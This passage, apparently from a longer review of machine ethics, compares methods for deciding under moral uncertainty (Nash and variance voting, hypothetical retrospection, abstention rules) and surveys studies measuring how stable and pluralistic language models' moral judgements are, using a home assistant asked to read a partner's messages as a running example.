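| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley never ranks first under deontology or utilitarianism, but it is close to the best option under both when X is large. Nash voting almost never chose it. Variance voting chose it when the credences in the two theories were similar, and over a wider range of credences as X rose. A home assistant that used Nash voting for a single decision would likewise never ask the partner, because "ask" ranks second under both of the developer's theories. The sub-agents did sometimes compromise after training against opponents whose theory they couldn't predict, which made tactical voting harder.

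Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the first trolley problem, scoring −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose doomsday, but having the option made it do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have flipped the switch. Adding doomsday increases the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, so dividing each theory's scores by their spread weakens the utilitarian preference for switching. In the simplified calculation with ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Nash voting did not have this problem. A designer could delete options that rank poorly under every theory, but this would fail if she added a theory that ranked doomsday highly, even with a tiny credence.

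Another experiment shows why each theory's scores must account for the compromise between theories. A guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Under a standard learning method, the utilitarian score for lying is calculated as if the agent will go on to push him. The agent therefore lies, but the deontological vote then often prevents the push. Lying without pushing is bad under deontology and achieves nothing under utilitarianism. A home assistant could make a similar mistake by unlocking the partner's phone and then refusing to open the messages. Ecoffet and Lehman's version of variance voting avoids this mistake by learning from the action the agent will actually take next, and Nash voting largely avoids it too.

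These results are illustrations and don't measure how often each method fails. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they reported the stage of training that seemed to them to best represent the equilibrium. They show that variance voting may never settle in some worlds, because the agent's choice of action affects which situations it meets, and this changes the spreads and can reverse the choice. They don't recommend one method for every purpose. All the scores were written by hand for tiny worlds, so the experiments don't show how a machine in a real home would recognise that it was about to lie or cause harm.

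### Choosing the plan with the fewest objections in hindsight

Another approach avoids putting theories on a common scale. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed *hypothetical retrospection*, in which a person imagines looking back on a choice from each way it could turn out. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) explain it with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice because the chance was a good one, while someone who takes the apple has to admit passing up that chance. The procedure therefore favours the coin without measuring how many apples a holiday is worth.

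Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turn this into an algorithm for choosing between plans with several steps. It first discards any plan that is no better than another by every standard and worse by at least one. For each remaining plan, it lists the possible outcomes and looks for objections. A theory objects to an outcome of one plan if both of these conditions hold:

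- another plan has a possible outcome that the theory prefers;
- the theory also expected the other plan to be better when the choice was made.

A plan's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it leads to an outcome open to objection, added up over the theories. The algorithm picks the plan with the lowest total. (Kolker and colleagues' formula counts every objecting argument separately, which isn't always equivalent to this definition, because a rival plan with more possible outcomes can then raise more objections.)

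Suppose that, on the messages item, "read" is certain to score 10 under the outcome-based theory. Asking the partner has a 60 per cent chance of getting an honest answer, which also scores 10, and a 40 per cent chance of getting a lie, which scores 5, so the average is 8, as before. Doing nothing scores 0. The rights-based theory simply forbids reading.

| Option | Outcome-based objection | Rights-based objection | Non-acceptability |
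|---|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | Never | Always | 1.0 |
| Ask the partner | If the partner lies | Never | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | Always | Never | 1.0 |

The algorithm chooses "ask" and can output the remaining objection, that the partner might lie. That objection is more useful than a weighted total to a person who wants to challenge the decision.

The designer can rank the theories or leave them equal, but she doesn't supply credences. An objection to a plan is invalid if a higher-ranked theory favours that plan. If the outcome-based theory ranked first, "read" would win with no valid objections. If the theories are equal, the result depends on how they are counted, as it does with My Favourite Theory. For example, if the designer split the outcome-based theory into three nearly identical versions, each would add an objection when the partner lied. The total for "ask" would rise to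 1.2, and "read" would win with 1.0. An objection also has the same weight however bad the outcome is, so a lie that led to a disaster would count no more than one that caused a small disappointment.

### The stolen insulin

Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a case from the philosophy of law. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the test, Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. If he goes to Carla's house, he has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If he takes her insulin, she has a 10 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes. He can also leave money to compensate her.

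| Theories and their ranks | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both, plus an absolute ban on stealing, all ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both ranked above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

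Kolker and colleagues note that the first result matches the intuition that Hal is in greater danger. They suggest that the plan is open to objection because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. But by their own rules, a theory concerned with Hal's welfare gives no grounds for objecting to the plan with the best expected result for him. The objection is more likely to come from the outcomes in which Carla dies. Her expected utility is −1.10. If her death scores −10, as in an earlier version of the case, her chance of dying is about 11 per cent, which is close to the 0.109.

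The absolute ban on stealing more than doubles the non-acceptability but doesn't prevent the theft. Among theories of equal rank, a prohibition only adds objections, so a designer who thinks a rule should never be broken has to rank it first. Kolker and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the last row to compensation, but that test also moved Carla's welfare down the ranking, which may explain part of the difference.

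The problem has 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner solved each version in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so they recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny. The planner takes the ranks and probabilities as inputs, and a few changes to the ranks determined whether Hal stole the insulin.

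### When to refer a decision to a person

All of these systems choose an action even when the case is close. A developer could instead let the system *abstain*, which means declining to answer and referring the decision to a person. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this in 1970. Suppose an error costs 1 and a referral costs c. If the system's top answer has a probability p of being correct, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if 1 − p is no greater than c. With a referral cost of 0.2, it answers when p is 0.8 or more. (At exactly 0.8 the two costs are equal.)

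To apply the rule, the system only needs to determine whether p is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a referral cost of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the system answers either way. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that such probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. An overconfident moral classifier will therefore answer cases that it should refer.

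One error may also be worse than the other. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, under which a system refers a case when the expected loss from its answer is at least the loss from referral. Suppose wrongly showing someone a partner's messages has a loss of 5, wrongly refusing has a loss of 1, and referral has a loss of 0.2. The assistant should then show the messages if the probability that this is acceptable is above 0.96, refuse if it is below 0.2, and otherwise refer the decision to a person.

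More labels can reduce referrals, but only on some items. Suppose two annotators have judged the item about reading a postcard left on the table, and both found it acceptable. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the next person will agree is 3/4, so the system refers the case. If ten annotators have all found it acceptable, the probability is 11/12 and the system answers. On the messages item, going from a 3–2 vote to a 300–200 vote raises the probability only from 0.57 to 0.60, and no number of further labels will bring a 60–40 item up to 0.8.

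This is true only if the system counts as correct when it matches a randomly chosen person's judgement. If the developer scores it against the majority label, more labels do make it answer rather than refer the decision. After a vote of 3–2, there is a 66 per cent chance that most of the population accepts the snooping, and after 30–20 the chance is 92 per cent. A system scored this way would stop referring the messages item, even though people still disagree about it just as much. If the target is normative, p has to be the probability that the action is right, which the labels alone can't provide.

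A developer who can distinguish model uncertainty from disagreement among annotators can send items with few labels to more annotators, but should refer contested items to someone with the authority to decide them.

### What a referral can achieve

Chow's rule gives a referral a fixed cost and ignores any mistakes by the person consulted. That is reasonable when a radiologist who is nearly always right checks a scan, but the reviewer of a contested item is likely to be one of the people who disagree. Suppose the assistant refers the messages case to someone drawn at random from the population that splits 60–40 in favour of "acceptable". Her verdict will differ from another random person's 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while an automatic answer of "acceptable" will differ 40 per cent of the time. Adding the referral cost of 0.20 gives an expected cost of 0.68 for asking her, compared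 with 0.40 for answering automatically.

By that measure, the referral makes things worse. The outcome would depend on who was on duty, because Anna would show the messages and Dora would refuse. Requiring two reviewers to agree would leave 48 per cent of these cases undecided.

Referring a decision to a person can still be worthwhile if she has something the system lacks. She may be able to find out whether the couple share their phones, which could settle a case that was merely ambiguous. She can explain her decision and answer for it, which Talat and colleagues thought a system like Delphi could not do. Or she may have a special right to decide. The partner who wrote the messages, for example, can consent to having them read, which would change the case itself. The suspicious user can't give that consent, so asking the user to confirm the decision would only look like human oversight.

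If no such person is available, the developer could ask a panel to set a policy for all cases of this kind, so that similar users get similar answers. The members would still disagree about privacy, but they could argue about it openly and revise the policy later.

Referral also takes time, and people can be harmed during the delay. In the trolley problem, an agent that pauses to consult someone lets the trolley hit the people on the track. In the insulin case, a ten-minute referral gives Hal a 60 per cent chance of dying before anyone replies. If a wrong decision is as bad as a death, and each counts as a loss of 1, the delay alone has an expected loss of 0.6. A system with two possible answers should never refer a case when the delay is that harmful, because its more probable answer has at least a 0.5 probability of being right, so acting on it has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

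The developer therefore has to set the penalty for referral separately for different kinds of case, and to choose what the system does while it waits for a reviewer. The home assistant withholds the messages during that time, as Dora and Emil would want. This is usually a sensible default, since the assistant can show the messages later but can't make someone forget them. But if the messages might reveal a planned assault, a day's delay could do more harm than wrongly disclosing them.

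## Testing a system when there is no agreed answer

Before releasing the home assistant, the developer must test how it handles items like the one about reading a partner's messages. Opinion is split 60–40, so she has no answer key, but she can question the system as often as she likes. Suppose she compares three candidate assistants by phrasing the question in five ways and asking each assistant every version many times.

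| Assistant | What it answers | Answers that match the majority label | Gap from the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Acceptable" every time | 100% | 0.4 |
| B | "Acceptable" in 60% of runs, whatever the phrasing | 60% | 0 |
| C | Always "acceptable" for three phrasings, always "wrong" for the other two | 60% | 0 |

The gap is the difference between the share of an assistant's answers that are "acceptable" and the share of people who answer "acceptable". Assistant A matches the majority but doesn't reflect the split. B and C reflect the split exactly and get the same two scores, although C is reacting to the wording. The table also leaves out the assistants' reasons.

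### Matching the majority

Accuracy against a majority label is most useful on clear items. A developer needs to know, for example, if an assistant approves of blackmail. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label on 88 to 89 per cent of the 500 ETHICS items, and four smaller open models matched it on 79 to 86 per cent.

Pairs of annotators also agreed with each other on 88 per cent of items, but the best models may still do less well than people, because a majority label is easier to match than another person's answer. With three annotators and two possible answers, 88 per cent agreement between pairs implies a two-to-one vote on about 18 per cent of items. The average annotator therefore matched the majority about 94 per cent of the time, partly because each annotator's own vote counted towards it.

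The score also doesn't show why a model lost points. A model that sided with the lone dissenter on half of the two-to-one items would lose nine percentage points without making a provable mistake.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* to compare the spread of models' answers with the spread of people's. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies, all from the Reddit forum that also supplied Scruples. They kept replies that blamed the post's author, counted as "unacceptable", and replies that blamed only the other party, counted as "acceptable".

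Models trained on Reddit may recognise the forum's stories and its typical verdicts. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma on average.

The filter makes memorised answers less likely, but it leaves the stories least typical of the forum. The models also judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings, while the commenters judged the original posts, so some differences between their judgments may come from details the retellings left out.

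Dropping the other verdicts can also make a dilemma look more one-sided, or more divided, than it was if many readers thought nobody was at fault. The paper reports that the two remaining verdicts make up 98.6 per cent of the total, but it also gives their shares as 63 and 27 per cent, which add up to 90. In Scruples, 14 per cent of judgements blamed nobody or everybody.

The researchers asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had. The average gap between a model's answers and people's ranged from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for DBRX. The other models were GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5 72B. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap to 0.22. The models came close to people's answers when at least nine out of ten people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap was about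 0.3 for the pooled models and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

The models' gap of 0.3 or more on the most divided dilemmas is better evidence of overconfidence than their overall average. The dataset has almost the same number of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from an even split to unanimity. If they are spread evenly within each level, a model that always gave the majority verdict and a model that tossed a coin on every dilemma would both have an average gap of 0.25 (ignoring chance variation in the samples). But on the most divided fifth of dilemmas, the first would have a gap of about 0.45 and the second about 0.05.

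Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar result using the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Larger language models shared people's overall preferences but applied them almost deterministically, while people's preferences were graded. The ten models in the Reddit study are now well behind the best available, so the exact gaps may not apply to current systems.

### Narrower values and a way to widen them

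Both the commenters and the models explained their judgements. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values in these explanations and sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for the commenters' ten most common. Nine values appear on both lists, but autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the commenters'.

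Some of this difference is expected, because thousands of people use more varied language than ten models do. But the difference also suggests that a user who asks a model about a dilemma will see fewer kinds of considerations than one who asks the forum.

The researchers then tried to widen the models' answers with a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling.

1. Estimate how often people mention each value when they discuss a given topic, such as family or work. The estimate combines the topic's own pattern with the pattern across the whole dataset, using a Dirichlet distribution.
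2. For each answer the model will give, draw a small set of values at random from that estimate and weight them by importance.
3. Put the values and weights in the prompt, and ask the model to judge the dilemma in light of them.

The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the pooled models to 8, which the researchers report as a 64.3 per cent improvement. On the dilemmas with the least agreement, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The ten values that models had favoured now made up 51.3 per cent of mentions. Profiles based on the broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement.

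Random values make a model's answers more varied, and on the most divided dilemmas flipping a coin would work about as well. But coin flips couldn't achieve a gap of 8 points over the whole dataset, so the method must preserve some of the model's ability to recognise clear cases. A harder test would use a new community. The researchers estimated the overall pattern of values from all the comments in the dataset, including those on the dilemmas they tested, so developers would first have to collect explanations from the people they want to represent.

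### Same verdict, different reasons

Two assistants might both label it wrong to read a partner's messages to find material for blackmail, but for different reasons. One bases its answer on the harm to the partner, and the other on the risk that the blackmailer gets caught. Their answers would probably differ if the blackmailer were certain to escape detection. Testing their reasons can reveal this difference before a user encounters such a case.

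In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators and models chose reasons for many of their verdicts from fixed lists. Where they could choose several moral principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If Dora chooses respect and honesty and Emil chooses respect and harm, they share one of three principles, so their overlap is one third.

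| Principles chosen for | Annotators with each other | Frontier models with each other | Annotators with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday actions | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The annotators' reasons overlapped with the models' only slightly less than with each other's, so low overlap partly reflects normal variation in the reasons people give. A consistent shift in the kind of reason is stronger evidence that the models and annotators differ. For excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent). One item asks whether someone is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators labelled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every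 model labelled it morally wrong.

Part of this may be a difference in how they read the form, since stealing a car *is* morally wrong. The study also had only five annotators, all from broadly Central European backgrounds. But it gives an example of a model that passes one test and does worse on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.7 and 88.9 per cent of items, yet Gemini's mix of reasons was substantially further from the annotators' than Claude's was.

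*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar mismatch in judgments of a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Reporting the fraud raised people's ratings of the doctor's character by 1.23 points, and it raised every model's ratings too. But it didn't raise people's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others, while the models' ratings of that motive rose by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Reporting also made people more suspicious that the doctor wanted to harm a colleague, an effect mostly absent from the models' ratings.

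Even the match in character ratings was weaker than it seemed. Llama's average ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four versions of the story, but it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost the same (4.09 and 4.08). A correlation based on four averages can easily be high despite a failure like this.

Models can also score poorly on reasons because the test is poor. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 to 72 per cent when they answered a sample of the dilemmas, but when they were asked to write the lists themselves, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria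 should be general. Rewriting these criteria raised the models' original scores by 18 points on average.

This is a good reason to ask a model for all the relevant considerations before concluding that it has missed some, but it is weaker evidence that the model can weigh them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points when it wrote lists, so the task doesn't separate strong models from weak ones well. The reasons a model writes down also may not be what produced its verdict.

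### Does the answer change when it shouldn't?

Stability tests need no human labels. The developer changes something that has no moral relevance and checks whether the verdict changes with it.

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models an early survey of this kind, called MoralChoice. It has 687 scenarios where one option is clearly better, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. The researchers asked each question in six forms, combining three templates with two orders of the options.

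Their measures can tell assistant B from assistant C. Let p_z be the split of answers under phrasing z, p̄ the average split over n phrasings, and H the entropy in bits, so that an even split has an entropy of 1. Then

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σ H(p_z) + (1/n) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the phrasing is fixed, and the second is the disagreement between phrasings. The researchers' consistency score is one minus the second term. B and C both have a total entropy of 0.97, but all of B's entropy is in the first term, which gives it a consistency of 1, while all of C's is in the second, which gives it a consistency of 0.03.

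Most models surveyed in 2023 chose the sensible action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 were among the exceptions. They had clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and often the same ones. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused this. Because the survey labels scenarios only as clear or ambiguous, it can't show whether these models were more confident than the actual split in people's opinions would justify.

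*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the stability of verdicts on longer stories. A language model rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B made 129,156 judgements of the rewritten versions. Surface changes, such as adding a remark about the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Changes of viewpoint, such as retelling the dilemma in the third person, flipped 24.3 per cent.

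When the models judged each original story three times with the same prompt, their verdicts varied on 8.3 per cent of stories on average. The researchers conclude that surface changes have little effect beyond this noise. But their comparison understates the effect, because three runs have more chances to differ than the single run used for each rewritten story. The comparable noise is probably between a third and two thirds of 8.3 per cent, so surface changes do seem to flip some verdicts, though not many.

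The viewpoint result is harder to interpret. Two reviewers found that all 100 rewritten stories they checked kept the central conflict. But readers may reasonably trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending their own conduct, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new viewpoint can change how intentional an act seems. If assistant C judges "I read my partner's messages" acceptable but "the main person read their partner's messages" wrong, it may be responding to such a cue, though it should still be able to identify the cue.

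The test's format had effects about as large. On a sample of unaltered stories, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where a developer usually puts standing instructions, changed 22.5 per cent. Models built to reason at length were also unstable. Verdicts were least stable where blame was unclear. Rewriting a story flipped 54 per cent of "no one at fault" verdicts but only 9 per cent of those that blamed the other party. "No one at fault" is one of the verdicts the Moral Dilemma Dataset leaves out.

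Irrelevant text elsewhere in the prompt can also change a model's answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories about subjects such as a picnic or a foul smell before MoralChoice scenarios. An unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 per cent less likely to follow the moral rule in clear cases. Pleasant and neutral stories also reduced this likelihood, so much of the drop came from having extra text at all. The stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, when it made everyday judgements from Delphi's training data. Irrelevant details may affect people too, since some experiments have found them more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls, though critics dispute such findings.

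### Stability in newer models

The problem persists in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The basic test uses two opposite wordings of the same question. Suppose an assistant answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time when the developer asks whether reading the messages is acceptable, and "yes" 50 per cent of the time when she asks whether it is wrong. It accepts the reading in 90 per cent of the first set of answers and in the 50 per cent of the second set where it answers "no". The average, 70 per cent, estimates its view, and the difference, 40 percentage points, measures its bias towards "yes".

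Huang also varied the order and labels of the answers to find what caused such pulls. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", out of a maximum of 1. Most of this pull came from the word itself and the rest from the position of the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, passed the basic test with a pull of only 0.08. But when the answers were neutral labels such as A and B, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but several larger ones with reasoning off.

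A developer can avoid much of this by having the model write its decision in its own words and using a second model to classify it. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3 per cent of these decisions, and the results were close to the tested models' numerical ratings. The developer still has to ask for a decision, because when van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a story with no instructions, the models often gave advice without a verdict.

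Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions that a system should meet whatever moral view it follows. For the home assistant, they would work like this:

- *Verdict stability*: rephrasing the request doesn't change how often the assistant shows the messages.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise along one dimension, the assistant may change its verdict at some point but shouldn't keep switching back and forth. If it shows messages that might reveal a minor theft, it shouldn't refuse for a major one and then agree again for a larger one still.
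- *Decisiveness*: the assistant treats identical cases alike. Always waiting for a person counts as decisive, but showing the messages in half of all runs doesn't.
- *Pareto viability*: the assistant never picks an option that everyone affected likes less than another permitted one. If both partners ask it to display the messages and its rules allow this, it shouldn't refuse.

The researchers tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent is instructed to wait for legal review while a chemical leak spreads. Each model made 10,500 decisions. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

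Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents are not yet something developers can meaningfully align. Three scripted scenarios with no human comparison are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since people's moral judgements also shift with framing. The results better support the practical lesson that a developer who tests an assistant with one phrasing may learn almost nothing about how it will treat a user who words the request differently.

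### Should a system mirror human disagreement?

Assistant B matches the human split perfectly but fails the test of decisiveness. The developer has to choose which of these results matters more.

The case for matching the split is that a system shouldn't present one side of a contested question as the answer. If millions of people ask about a partner's messages and all receive assistant A's verdict, the advice leaves out the views of Dora, Emil and everyone who agrees with them. Russo and colleagues add that people probably most want advice on ambiguous dilemmas, where models matched people worst.

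But each user normally sees only one answer. With assistant B, two people in the same situation would get opposite advice nearly half the time, and neither would learn that opinion was divided. Someone hoping for permission could ask twice and have an 84 per cent chance of hearing "acceptable" at least once. B would also match its users' own judgements less often than A does, as would a randomly chosen reviewer.

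A system that mirrors public opinion also reproduces its prejudices. If 30 per cent of a population thinks that landlords may turn away tenants from an ethnic minority, a system that mirrors them perfectly will approve of this in 30 per cent of its replies. A system that always condemned the practice would miss the target by 0.3, although the developer presumably wants that system. Closely matching the human share is therefore a sensible goal for predicting opinion but not for giving advice.

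Sorensen and colleagues (2024, cited by Libert and colleagues) distinguish three ways for a system to be pluralistic. Assistant B offers *distributional* pluralism. A *steerable* system answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a particular religious tradition. An *Overton* system presents the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. Russo and colleagues suggest this last approach for users who ask only once.

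The developer could therefore build an assistant D that replies, "About three in five people would accept this, but many others think it violates your partner's privacy," and then explains both views. If she scores the share it states, its gap from the human split is zero. Because it gives every user the same answer, it can also pass the stability tests. Much of the conflict between the tests arises when an assistant expresses disagreement through random verdicts instead of describing it.

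Assistant D still needs a moral standard for deciding which views to present as reasonable. It can accurately report that 30 per cent of people support discrimination, but it shouldn't present discrimination as one of two reasonable options. That standard can't come from how people's answers are divided, because those answers include the prejudice. Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to check Delphi for prejudice, and a developer who does the same has to defend the choice on moral grounds.

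When the suspicious partner asks the assistant to open the messages, a balanced reply isn't enough either. The developer should test whether the assistant follows the policy she has chosen, under many phrasings and at different stakes.
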